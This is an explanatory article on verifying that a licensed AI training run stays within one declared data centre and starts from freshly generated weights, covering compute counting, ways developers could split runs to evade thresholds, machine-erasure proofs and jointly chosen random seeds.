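# Checking that an AI training run stays in one data centre and starts from fresh weights

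## What the two checks are for

An AI training run is the long computation that turns a neural network filled with random numbers into a working model. Governments have begun to attach legal duties to the largest runs, measured by the number of arithmetic operations. Some proposals would also require companies to get a licence before they start. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* is a short brief on how outsiders could check what AI companies do. It sketches a system in which companies announce a large run in advance and the owners of the computing hardware check for that announcement before granting access.

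A regulator could attach two conditions to such a licence. The whole run must take place in one declared data centre, and it must start from newly generated random numbers, so that it carries over nothing learned in earlier training. Both conditions protect the count, because a company that could split a run between buildings or across years could keep every part under a limit that the whole run would break. The developer is the licensed company that trains the model, and the inspector is whoever checks compliance for the regulator. Technical papers usually call them the prover and the verifier.

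### How training works

A language model is mostly a long list of numbers, called its weights. The model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights to predict the next token from the ones so far. Before training, a program fills the list with random values, called the starting weights. A model with these weights produces gibberish.

Training repeats one operation, called a gradient step. The chips run the model on a batch of text to predict each next token, measure the error, and work backwards through the network to find which way each weight should move to reduce it. The list of these directions is the gradient. An algorithm called the optimiser then moves every weight a little, and the next step begins with a new batch. For each weight, the optimiser usually also stores a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. These averages make up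 the optimiser state, and they normally start at zero.

The developer periodically saves the weights, usually together with the optimiser state, as a checkpoint. Checkpoints are mainly for recovering from breakdowns, since a run can restart from the last one and lose only a little work. With a checkpoint, a run can also be stopped deliberately and resumed much later, even a year later, in another building and under another company's name.

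Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, makes a good worked example. It is well behind the present frontier, but few developers have published as much about a large run as Meta did in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) each they fill 810 GB, and one of the Nvidia H100 chips that Meta used holds 80 GB, so it takes eleven chips merely to store them. A checkpoint from which training can properly resume is larger. The usual recipe saves the weights at 32 bits along with the two averages at 32 bits, which makes twelve bytes per weight and roughly 5 TB in all. (That total is an estimate from the recipe; Meta gives a range per chip, from 1 MB to 4 GB.)

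Meta spread the model over groups of 128 chips and ran 128 such groups in parallel, for a total of 16,384 chips. Each group processed its own share of a 16-million-token batch and computed its own gradient. The groups had to combine their gradients before the next step, or they would have ended up with 128 different models. At that batch size, the whole run takes about a million steps, one roughly every six seconds, and the groups exchange gradients at every step over links that carry 400 gigabits a second. This is why large runs, including Meta's, were done inside single buildings. Low-communication training, in which groups of chips train separately for many steps between exchanges, has since reduced the need to keep a run in one building.

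### Counting the computation

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication. For an ordinary "dense" model, in which every weight takes part in processing every token, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

C is the total number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight per token. The forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations, which adds four. For the Llama model, this gives 6 × 405 billion weights × 15.6 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

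An estimate from the hardware roughly agrees. Each chip sustained about 400 trillion operations a second, so the full set would have needed about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, puts the run at 72 days. Restarts and slow periods could plausibly account for the difference.

The formula needs more care with mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, follows the usual convention of counting only the active weights. It gives a figure of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for Trinity Large, which has 13 billion active weights out of 400 billion. Counting all 400 billion would give about thirty times as much and put the model above the threshold in EU law.

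In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain why it is useful to count the operations used in training, known as compute, when the worry is about what a model can do. A developer can estimate compute before the run begins, and outsiders can potentially check it without seeing the model. Compute also tracks cost and, loosely, capability. They concede that the link to capability has weakened, because newer models gain a good deal from long reasoning during use and from training on text that other models wrote. They still consider compute the best measure available before a model's release.

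### Two ways to keep each part small

If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, the Llama run would use almost four times that much compute, so a developer who wanted to stay below the limit would have to split the run into four parts.

| Arrangement | Chips in each part | Tokens in each part | FLOP in each part | What passes between parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unbroken run | 16,384 | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | nothing |
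| Four sites at the same time | 4,096 | 3.9 trillion | 9.5 × 10^24 | updates, throughout the run |
| Four runs in succession | 16,384 | 3.9 trillion | 9.5 × 10^24 | one checkpoint of about 5 TB at each handover |

A developer can divide the run in space by having four data centres train the same model together and exchange updates over a network. They finish in about the time one large site would take, plus any delay from the slower communication. The developer can also divide the run in time by keeping all the chips in one building, stopping after 18 days, declaring the model finished, and starting a "new" run from the old run's final weights. If the optimiser state and the training schedule carry over each time, the fourth run ends where an unbroken run would have.

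Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, treat both successive and parallel splitting of a training run as "compute structuring". The term comes from finance, where structuring means splitting a large payment into small ones to stay below a reporting limit. They rate successive splitting as the easiest way to cheat, because the technical work hardly changes. They thought parallel splitting was harder, because the experiments they cite had linked only four servers of eight chips each. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, models more recent methods and concludes that a well-funded developer could now use parallel splitting for training runs that exceed the thresholds in current law.

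*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) is more reassuring. It argues that, with a well-placed threshold, an evader would have to spread the work over more than ten computing providers, and that it would be very difficult to find that many with enough capacity without being noticed. But the number of parts is the size of the run divided by the limit. The Llama run would need four parts under a limit of 10^25, and a developer that owns four data centres needs no outside provider.

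### Why neither condition works alone

Suppose a licence requires training to stay at a single site but puts no condition on the starting weights. The developer first trains on 11.7 trillion tokens, either somewhere else or in the same hall the year before. It then brings the checkpoint in on a portable drive and trains on the last 3.9 trillion tokens under the licence. No training traffic crosses the site's boundary during the licensed run, so an inspector who watches every cable finds a compliant run of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, although the finished model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in total.

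The count is just as wrong if the run starts from fresh weights but uses more than one data centre. The inspector can regenerate the starting weights from their seed, the short number from which a known algorithm produces all of them, and find that they match. But if three other data centres send in updates from the first step on, the count on site is again 9.5 × 10^24, too low by a factor of four.

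If both conditions hold, all the computing that directly changed the weights took place inside the data centre and after the starting date. The inspector can then set an upper limit on that computing without relying on the developer's records. By Epoch AI's figure, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 16,384 of them running at full speed for 72 days can perform no more than about 10^26 operations.

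An older model can still pass on part of what it learned by writing training text for the new one, a practice known as distillation. This does not require anyone to touch the starting weights or the cables, so neither condition prevents it, and an inspector has to look for it in the finished model.

### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models both use compute to decide which models are subject to extra duties. Neither law requires a training run to stay in one data centre or start from fresh weights.

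The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model above that threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which places it in the class with systemic risk. The text consolidated to 27 July 2026, which postdates the amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), marks no change to this article. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess risks, report incidents and ensure cybersecurity, on top of the documentation and copyright duties that apply to general-purpose models more widely. None of these duties concerns where the training happens or which weights it starts from. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover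 or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the duties as published safety frameworks, incident reporting, internal governance and whistleblower protection. Again, none of these duties concerns sites or starting weights. The Llama run would be above the European threshold but below California's. The federal Executive Order 14110 required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but Rahman notes that it was in effect only from October 2023 to January 2025.

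Both surviving laws count computation cumulatively. The EU text refers to the "cumulative amount of computation", and according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, the Californian total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. In law, a developer therefore gains nothing by splitting a run into stages over time, but a regulator can only add up the stages it knows about. A fresh-start condition is far easier to check, because the regulator has to examine only the weights on the day the run starts instead of the developer's whole history.

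EU regulators assume that companies will reuse old weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies an existing model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the Llama model, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold.

A 2025 treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues, which Rahman summarises, comes closest to a one-site rule. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be registered, partly to make it difficult to train across many small sites.

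### What the conditions cost an honest developer

Large developers already train across several data centres, mainly because of electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples. The largest runs at the time drew well over 100 megawatts, and the paper cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. That much power is hard to supply to one site and much easier to split among several. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* quotes the analyst Dylan Patel as saying that Microsoft alone has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. Training at three sites is therefore a normal business arrangement, and an inspector who finds it has found a violation only if a licence forbids it.

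How much a one-site rule would restrict developers depends on the size of the run. The Llama cluster needed about 27 megawatts of installed power and fitted in one building, so the rule would not have restricted Meta. But in 2024, Epoch AI forecast that a run that kept to the trend would need about 6 gigawatts by 2030. It thought a single campus could supply 2 to 5 gigawatts and a network of sites 2 to 45. On those numbers, the largest runs would have to shrink, take longer or wait for a bigger campus under the rule. However, Transformer points out that companies still go to great trouble to build giant data centres, which suggests that they lose substantial efficiency when they train across several. Many developers would probably choose one site anyway if it had enough power.

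The fresh-start condition also burdens developers, who often update their models by building new versions on old weights. Under this condition, they would have to repeat the whole training run for each new version. In the Llama case, that would take another 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, when an update might have needed a small fraction of that. It seems reasonable to reserve both conditions for runs large enough to justify the burden.

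Regulators have a reason to accept some of this burden. Most schemes for monitoring AI hardware assume that frontier training happens in large, identifiable data centres, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such schemes, calls that assumption increasingly fragile. A one-site licence makes training at such a site a requirement that an inspector can check.

### A developer who wants to look compliant

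The tests an inspector needs depend on how a developer would cheat. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a design for monitoring large training runs, Shavit (2023) borrows from cryptography the idea of a "covert adversary", a developer that may break the rules for profit, but only if it can still appear to have kept them. This fits a licensed company fairly well, since it has a business to lose and has agreed to inspections.

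A developer that cheats in this way lets the inspector in, answers questions and hands over tidy records. Honest developers also own fibre links between their sites, keep old checkpoints and move terabytes in and out of their buildings every day, so these are weak evidence of cheating. The inspector learns more from specific claims that would be false if the developer had cheated, and from records that would cost more to forge than the developer would gain by cheating.

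The assumption leaves out a developer who never applies for a licence and trains at an undeclared site. For that case, Shavit proposes tracking chips through the supply chain so that no one can secretly accumulate enough for the training run.

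## Writing licence conditions that can be tested

A licence condition that requires a training run to start from nothing has to ask for something other than all-zero weights, because a model that starts from all zeros cannot learn. All-zero weights would otherwise be easy to check, since an inspector could search the file for any other number.

### Why all-zero weights do not train

Take a small network with two layers of weights. Input number k reaches hidden unit j through the weight A_jk. The unit adds up its weighted inputs to get z_j, applies a fixed function φ, and passes on the result, h_j = φ(z_j). The output is the sum of all the h_j, each multiplied by a second weight B_j. If e is the output minus the right answer, and training minimises half of e squared, the gradients are:

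gradient for B_j = e × h_j

gradient for A_jk = e × B_j × φ′(z_j) × x_k

Here x_k is the input and φ′ is the slope of φ. If every weight is zero, every z_j is zero. Commonly used choices of φ give φ(0) = 0, so every h_j is zero too, and so is the first gradient. The second gradient is zero because it contains the factor B_j, which is zero. The first training step therefore leaves every weight at zero, and so does every later step. If the network also has a bias (a constant added to the output), training can still change it. A language model of this kind would learn only how often each token occurs, not which token follows which.

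Setting all the weights to the same non-zero number hardly helps, because the hidden units in each layer then compute the same value, receive the same gradient and stay identical after every step. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) rejects all-zero weights for the same reason, noting that each hidden layer would behave as if it had a single neuron. In the Llama model, a layer with 53,248 hidden units would act like a single unit. *Numerical Stability and Initialization*, a chapter of an online textbook, includes a small test with 16 hidden units. The largest difference between any two units' gradients was 0.00 with equal weights and, depending on the software, between 0.09 and 0.21 with random weights.

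There are exceptions, but a regulator could not rely on any of them. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that dropout, which switches off random units during training, would break the symmetry. Tiny irregularities in the chips' arithmetic can also break it. *Beyond Signal Propagation* (2020) describes networks in which only this hardware noise could make the units differ. In several runs, the units separated too slowly for the model to recover fully within 200 passes over the data.

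### Parts that may start at zero

A condition that required every weight to be random would also be wrong, because biases often start at zero, and so does the optimiser state.

Some large blocks of weights can also start at zero. Modern language models consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input and passes on the sum. If the last matrix in a block is zero, the correction is zero and the input passes through unchanged. Training can still change that matrix, because the gradient for B_j above depends on h_j and not on B_j. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) makes this point about the feed-forward part of a transformer, which becomes active after a single update. *NeoMME* (2026), a model for text and images, starts the last matrix of both its attention and feed-forward parts at zero. In the language-model tests in *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026), starting these matrices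 at zero gave better results than starting them with small random numbers.

If Meta had done this with the Llama model, about 144 billion of the 405 billion starting weights would have been zero, based on the dimensions Meta published. An inspector who expected every weight to be random would have wrongly rejected more than a third of the file.

It is even possible to do without random numbers. Zhao, Schäfer and Anandkumar (2021), in *ZerO Initialization*, build all the starting weights from two fixed patterns. Most layers start as an identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which passes its input through unchanged. This fails where a layer is wider than its input, because the extra units receive nothing. In a test on images of 784 pixels, the middle layer never used more than 784 dimensions, however wide the authors made it. For the widening layers they therefore use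 a Hadamard matrix, a grid of +1s and −1s that repeats this block at ever larger scales:

| | |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 |

Each hidden unit then receives a different combination of the inputs, so the units differ from the start. Image classifiers trained this way matched the best results from random weights, and their final accuracy varied 20–40% less between runs.

*Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses cosine waves and similar patterns as starting weights in a model that classifies heart rhythms. Shkolnikov also fixed the order of the data and avoided chip operations that give varying results. Separate runs on the same hardware then produced identical trained weights, as confirmed by their hashes.

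Such schemes would suit an inspector well because anyone who knows the architecture can recompute the starting weights without a seed. But the heart-rhythm model has 1.83 million weights and the Llama model has more than 200,000 times as many, so a licence should probably permit these schemes without requiring them.

### What a fresh start has to mean

What matters, then, is where the starting weights came from. A workable clause could read:

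> Before the first training step, the developer removes all previously trained weights from every machine used in the run. It then generates all starting weights inside the declared site using the declared procedure, whose only inputs are the architecture and the seed, and sets the optimiser state to zero.

The second sentence matters most. Shavit proposes a similar rule for every training run, requiring a known random-number generator and a short seed, so that nobody can split one long run into several. Without such a rule, a developer could even present a fully trained model as random starting weights and claim that training had not yet begun.

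The limit on inputs matters because a procedure that reads a large data file could load an old checkpoint. A seed of a few dozen digits is too short to store anything a model has learned.

The first sentence is harder to enforce. No inspector can show that a company has deleted every copy of an old model, because a 5 TB checkpoint fits on a portable drive. The clause therefore covers only the machines in the run: the memory of the chips and their host computers, the local disks, and any shared storage they can reach. Clearing these makes it harder to swap in old weights an hour after the start, but it does not prove that the start was fresh. If a company also serves customers from the same building, it has to keep the serving machines on a separate network, because they hold trained weights all day.

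### What counts as one data centre

"One data centre" could mean a building, a campus, a single network or a group of linked sites. The definition affects how much the inspector has to watch and how large a run the developer can carry out.

A licence condition that limits the training run to a single building is the easiest to inspect, because the building has one set of walls and a limited number of places where cables enter. The Llama cluster would have met this condition. But a developer with two adjacent halls would break it by running a cable between them, even though this adds almost nothing to the risk.

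A campus, meaning several buildings inside one fence under one operator, avoids that problem and can draw far more power. But the licence needs a map of the campus, or the developer can apply the word to a much larger area.

The third option defines the site as every machine that can exchange data with the training chips without going through a listed gateway, whatever building it is in. This fits the purpose best, since updates from elsewhere have to arrive over some connection or on a physical drive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes a partly similar approach, treating chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they are networked to work together.

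The bandwidth figure alone would not be enough. At 25 gigabits a second, a full 810 GB copy of the Llama weights takes a little over four minutes to send, so two groups of chips that exchanged updates once an hour could easily stay below the limit.

Hardware could eventually help to enforce either kind of boundary. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes chips that connect only to other chips on an approved list, and chips that prove roughly where they are by answering a signed message quickly. Light travels 30 km in a tenth of a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within that time is at most 15 km away. This is precise enough to reveal that a chip is in another city, but not which of two neighbouring halls it is in.

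A network definition also has a weakness, because two halls 1,000 km apart could count as one network if a private fibre connects them. It seems best to combine the two tests by defining the declared site as a single network boundary that lies entirely within one mapped campus.

A regulator could instead license several sites for one run, which may be the only way to power the largest runs. The total stays correct as long as inspectors monitor every site and add up the computing. But four sites have four boundaries and up to six direct connections between them, and inspectors must match hashes to confirm that whatever leaves one site arrives unchanged at another. Scher and colleagues allow many sites, but a country may not spread its chips over so many that monitoring becomes infeasible, and the treaty's technical body can order it to consolidate them. A national licence could require one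 site by default and allow several monitored sites only if the developer shows that no available campus has enough power.

### What the developer declares before the start

An inspector can only compare a run with what the developer said it would be. The declaration therefore has to be specific enough that cheating would make some part of it false. For the Llama run, it might have looked like this:

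| Item | Example entry | What it helps to expose |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 16,384 H100s and all spares, with serial numbers and positions | Undeclared chips |
| Links | A map of the internal network and every cable that crosses the boundary, with its capacity | Updates from another site |
| Architecture | 126 layers, 405 billion weights | A larger model than the licence allows |
| Code | The complete training program and its hash | A hidden instruction to load old weights |
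| Data | A commitment to 15.6 trillion tokens in their planned order, about 62 TB at four bytes each | Training on undeclared data |
| Seed procedure | The generator, the way of drawing the seed, and the parts that start at zero | Starting weights from an earlier model |
| Compute budget | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, plus a margin for failures | Extra training |
| Permitted changes | A closed list, with a log entry for each use | Unapproved changes passed off as routine |

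Shavit suggests that the developer commit to its settings and data before training, when it does not yet know what weights will result. A developer that wanted to invent a false training history for a model would then have to do so before the model existed. This works less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because much of the data does not exist until the run is under way. For this kind of training, the developer could commit to the tasks and the scoring program beforehand and log the attempts as they happen.

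A hash binds the developer to a file, but an inspector cannot tell from the hash what the file contains. Scher and colleagues would therefore let inspectors examine all the code and data, under supervision and with a log of who looked at what. The inspectors could do this at the training facility but could not take away any storage device or data. This is intrusive, but it is hard to see how anyone could rule out a hidden loading instruction without reading the code.

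The list of permitted changes has to cover the routine adjustments engineers make during a run. Meta raised the batch size during the Llama run and adjusted the mix of training data several times. A licence that froze every setting would have made these ordinary decisions violations. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors approve a set of small changes in advance and that the developer report each one when it makes it. The list might include lowering the step size, skipping a damaged batch, replacing a broken chip with a declared spare, and changing the proportions of declared data sources. Loading outside weights, adding a link across the boundary or enlarging the model would need a new approval.

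### Restarts, borrowed parts and updates

Large runs fail often. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of the Llama run, or roughly one every three hours. After most failures, the developer loads the last checkpoint and continues, which is technically the same operation as starting a "new" run from an old model. The two differ in the checkpoint's history, so the licence can allow a restart if the developer logged that checkpoint's hash during the same run, before the failure, and if the count of operations continues from that point.

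With this rule, the length of the interruption matters little. A developer could stop for six months and resume under the same licence. If it had trained the model elsewhere in the meantime, the hash would no longer match.

The compute budget needs to allow for lost work. If each of those 466 interruptions had wasted ten minutes, the cluster would have lost 78 hours. The log should list abandoned steps separately, because they use chip time but don't contribute to the final weights. If the developer abandons a run and draws a new seed, the inspector should treat it as a new start and repeat the opening checks.

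A developer may want to attach a pre-trained component, such as an image encoder, which turns pictures into numbers the language model can use. Strictly, this violates the fresh-start condition even if the encoder's weights never change, because the finished model relies on earlier training. But a total ban would force developers to repeat much harmless work, and an encoder that took 10^22 FLOP to train would add less than 0.03% to the Llama total. The regulator could allow such a component if the developer declares its hash and origin and adds its training compute to the budget, and if that compute stays below a small cap, perhaps 1% of the run. A developer that cannot document the compute should leave the component out.

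The exemption should not cover a large model grown from a smaller one. A developer can double the width of a trained network by copying its weights. *SPARKLING* (2026), a study of this technique, explains that the copies receive identical gradients and stay identical unless the developer separates them. It adds that copying is attractive because the larger network carries on smoothly from the smaller one's performance. The enlarged network has a new architecture and file size, but it still inherits performance that a fresh start is meant to exclude.

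Fine-tuning adapts a finished model with further training, so it cannot start from fresh weights. If the model came from a licensed run, the regulator already has the hash of its final weights and a verified count of its training operations. The simplest solution is a second type of licence that requires the starting weights to match that hash and adds the new operations to the old total. Another 10^24 FLOP of training would bring the Llama model from 3.8 × 10^25 to 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

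Models that predate the licensing system have no verified count of training compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP existed in mid-2025, and the weights of many are public. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so the draft treaty caps further training of any older model at 10^23 FLOP. A licensing regulator could adopt a similar cap, but would have to set it to suit its own threshold.

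### What published proposals would require

None of the four proposals compared here contains both conditions, and none requires a run to stay at one site.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed procedure. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, and the Llama run would be 38 times the limit, but runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could go ahead under supervision. American and Chinese inspectors, "physically present at the training facility", would have to approve each one in writing. That wording implies a single facility. The treaty would also require large chip clusters to be in declared facilities and restrict research on training methods that would work outside them. But none of its articles on training, chips or research confines a run to one facility or requires it to start from new weights.

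Aguirre would require registration for training runs above 10^25 FLOP and prohibit those above 10^27. The Llama run would only need to be registered under these limits. The proposal has no site or fresh-start condition because it tries to count all the compute behind a model, including the training of any earlier model it builds on or learns from. As with the cumulative totals in current law, this works only if the regulator knows the model's whole history.

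An informal set of rules posted on an online forum combines the two ideas. It would count all computation behind a model back to September 2021, but under a safe harbour, a developer need not account for earlier inputs if every number in the run starts either as random noise or as data that provably existed before that date. Developers can choose to meet this fresh-start condition in return for less paperwork. It is stricter than the clause above in one respect, since the date would exclude training text written by recent models.

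Shavit is the only one of the four to make a fresh start compulsory.

| Proposal | Before the run | During the run | One site? | Fresh start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Code, data, compute estimate and written approval | Checkpoints on request, monitoring of chips, power to pause | No, but large clusters only in declared facilities | No, but a cap on further training of older models |
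| Aguirre | Registration above 10^25 FLOP | Usage reports from chips, regular renewal of permission for large clusters | No | No, counts earlier models instead |
| Forum rules | Count of earlier computation | Inspectors test the model and can pause the run | No | Optional, as a safe harbour |
| Shavit | Known generator and short seed, with early commitment to data and settings as a further option | Chips log occasional snapshots of the weights | No | Yes |

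## Checking the starting weights

On the first day of a licensed run, the inspector goes through the fresh-start clause in order. The developer clears its machines, generates the starting weights from a seed and sets the optimiser state to zero. Generating the weights from a seed gives the inspector the strongest evidence of the three steps and takes less than an hour on one computer, while clearing the machines takes much longer and gives weaker evidence.

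### Clearing the machines

Chip memory is easy to overwrite. Nvidia's driver, the software through which a computer controls its AI chips, routinely overwrites it to stop one program from reading what another left behind. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of these chips, describes how the driver normally sends the overwriting commands to the part of the chip that copies data. In the chip's confidential-computing mode, the study finds, the driver instead sends signed commands to a separate security processor, so that other software on the machine cannot tamper with them. Cutting the power also erases chip memory, usually within seconds, but does not erase the disks.

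An inspector who watches all this still has to trust the reports from the developer's machines. A proof of secure erasure reduces the need for this trust. The machine fills its memory with random-looking numbers, and the inspector asks for the values at randomly chosen locations, with a deadline for each answer. These numbers can't be compressed, so a machine that can return all of them has no room left in memory for anything else.

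The Llama cluster had about 1.3 petabytes of chip memory, so an old model of 810 GB would take up 0.06% of it. If the developer kept that much memory back, each question would have a 0.06% chance of being about a missing number. About 7,500 questions would have a 99% chance of exposing the gap.

The harder problem is producing the numbers. In the earliest protocol, from 2010, the inspector sends as much random data as the memory can hold, according to the survey by Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*. Over a single link of 400 gigabits a second, 1.3 petabytes would take more than seven hours. In several later protocols the inspector sends only a short key, and the machine computes the numbers from it. But then a dishonest machine could store nothing and recompute each answer on request. To prevent this, the designers make each number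 depend on several earlier ones:

L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))

L(n) is the number for location n, H is a hash function, p₁ to pₖ are the earlier locations it depends on, and ‖ means "joined end to end". A machine that has deleted L(n) must recompute a long chain of other numbers before it can recompute L(n), so it misses the deadline.

The engineering firm Amodo Design tried this on AI hardware, using a method from Bursuc and colleagues' *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024). According to its *Memory Wipes*, the tests assumed a deadline of one millisecond, in which the main processor could compute about 40,900 hashes. The engineers therefore arranged the numbers so that recomputing a missing one would take at least 65,536 hashes. They also used different hash functions for the main processor and the AI chip, so that the faster AI chip could not recompute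 missing numbers for the main processor.

Filling 130 GiB of memory as one large block would have taken about 61 hours, because the machine would have had to compute about 2,000 intermediate numbers for every one it kept. Splitting the memory into smaller blocks made this much faster. Amodo Design scaled up its results from H200 chips and estimated that filling the memory of one tray of the newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes. Disks are much slower. A drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB a second averaged 160 MiB a second over a full terabyte. At that rate, filling a tray with 15 TB of disks would take more than 24 hours.

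All the machines have to do this at the same time, or the developer can keep moving the old model to machines the inspector isn't checking. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper on treaty verification, Cankaya estimates that reading from a server's own memory takes roughly 0.1 microseconds and reading from another server's memory takes one or two. The deadline does not prevent such moves, because both times are far below a millisecond. Cankaya also knows of no demonstration that a timing probe on the network can distinguish the two kinds of read. The inspector therefore has to disconnect the machines from each other or fill everything at once, including any disks and network switches that could hold data.

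Some memory is always left unerased, because the machine needs room for its operating system and the erasing program. Amodo Design hopes to get the unerased amount below 1 GiB. If each of the Llama cluster's 2,048 eight-chip servers had 1 GiB unerased, the total would be about 2.2 TB, enough to hold two complete copies of the old model in pieces spread across the servers. The evidence on erasure comes mostly from much smaller machines. Gil-Pons and colleagues compared seven protocols on three devices, the largest of which had 440 kilobytes of memory.

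Disks are the bigger burden. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes Meta's 240-petabyte storage system, which could sustain 2 TB a second. Overwriting all of it at that speed would take about 33 hours. A run needs only 62 TB for the training data and about 5 TB for each checkpoint the developer keeps, so it would be quicker to disconnect the old storage and attach new drives whose contents the inspector has checked.

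Erasing the cluster gives the inspector a known starting point. Anything as large as a model must then come in through an entrance that someone can watch. Erasure does not prove that no old copy exists, since one could be on a portable drive outside, and a 400-gigabit link can copy an 810 GB model back in about 16 seconds.

For a national licence, it seems enough to cut the power, disconnect the old storage and list whatever the developer attaches afterwards. A full proof of erasure that includes the disks could leave 16,384 chips idle for a day or more, which is over 1% of the run. That delay may be justified in a treaty between rival states.

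### A seed that neither side controls

Once the machines are clear, the developer needs random numbers to set the starting weights. Shavit's rule requires a known generator and a short seed, but leaves open who picks the seed.

If the developer picks the seed for the starting weights, it could choose one in January, train from the resulting weights for six months at an undeclared site, and apply for a licence in July with the same seed. The inspector would regenerate the starting weights and find that they match. If the developer then managed to swap in its six-month-old checkpoint, that checkpoint would have been trained from the approved starting weights and would have a genuine training record. To rule this out, the seed must not exist before the first day of the declared run.

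The developer could also try many seeds and keep the one it liked best, but this is a smaller worry. Even with a million seeds, every set of starting weights would be random and contain nothing learned. The developer could gain at most a slightly better start, and it would have to train from each one for a while to find out which was best.

If the inspector alone picked the seed, an official could choose it carelessly or leak it to the developer months early. The developer would also have to trust the inspector, because in a treaty between rival states, the inspecting side could look for a seed that makes the model train badly. Finding one would be expensive for a model of this size, but the developer should not have to rely on that.

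Cryptographers have a standard solution for two parties who want to toss a fair coin without trusting each other, and it works here too:

1. The developer draws a random 256-bit number, r_D, and gives the inspector its hash. The inspector draws r_I and gives the developer its hash. Neither can now change its number, and neither knows the other's.
2. The developer reveals r_D, and the inspector checks it against the hash. The inspector then reveals r_I, and the developer does the same check.
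3. Both compute the seed, s = H(r_D ‖ r_I ‖ licence number).

The seed is unpredictable as long as at least one of the two parties drew its number at random and kept it secret. Without the exchange of hashes, whoever revealed their number second could first try millions of numbers to find one that produced a combined seed they wanted.

Whoever reveals last in the second step learns the seed first and can refuse to continue if they dislike it. The developer should reveal first, because the inspector has less reason to refuse. Failed exchanges should go into the licence record, since each repeat gives someone another chance at a seed they prefer.

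This does not protect against an official who secretly gives r_I to the developer in advance. A third input would help, such as a random number that a public service broadcasts on the morning of the run. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for auditing training, similarly hashes the developer's commitments together with public randomness that appears only after the commitments are made, but it uses the result to choose which parts of the training the auditors examine.

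The seed can also depend on the training data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes hashing every item in the dataset, joining the hashes, adding a 32-bit number of the developer's choice, and hashing the result to get the seed. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one document completely changes the order, so a developer cannot design data to push known weights in a chosen direction.

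On its own, this would not show when the run started, because a developer that has the data can compute the seed at any time. But the two methods can be combined. If the developer has already handed over a hash that commits it to its dataset, both sides can add that hash to the third step with almost no extra work.

### Regenerating the weights

A public generator G turns the seed and the declared architecture into the complete list of starting weights:

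W0 = G(s, architecture)

The best generators compute weight number i directly from the seed s and i, without computing all the earlier weights. Each chip can then produce its own share, so only the program and a 32-byte seed have to be loaded into the cluster, rather than a large file of weights.

The inspector runs the same generator on its own machine. W0 fills 1.62 TB at 32 bits per weight, but the machine can generate, hash and discard it one piece at a time. At a billion weights a second, a modest rate for one AI chip, generating the 405 billion weights takes about seven minutes. Hashing them at 2 GB a second takes another 14 minutes. The inspector then compares the hashes with those of the weights in the cluster.

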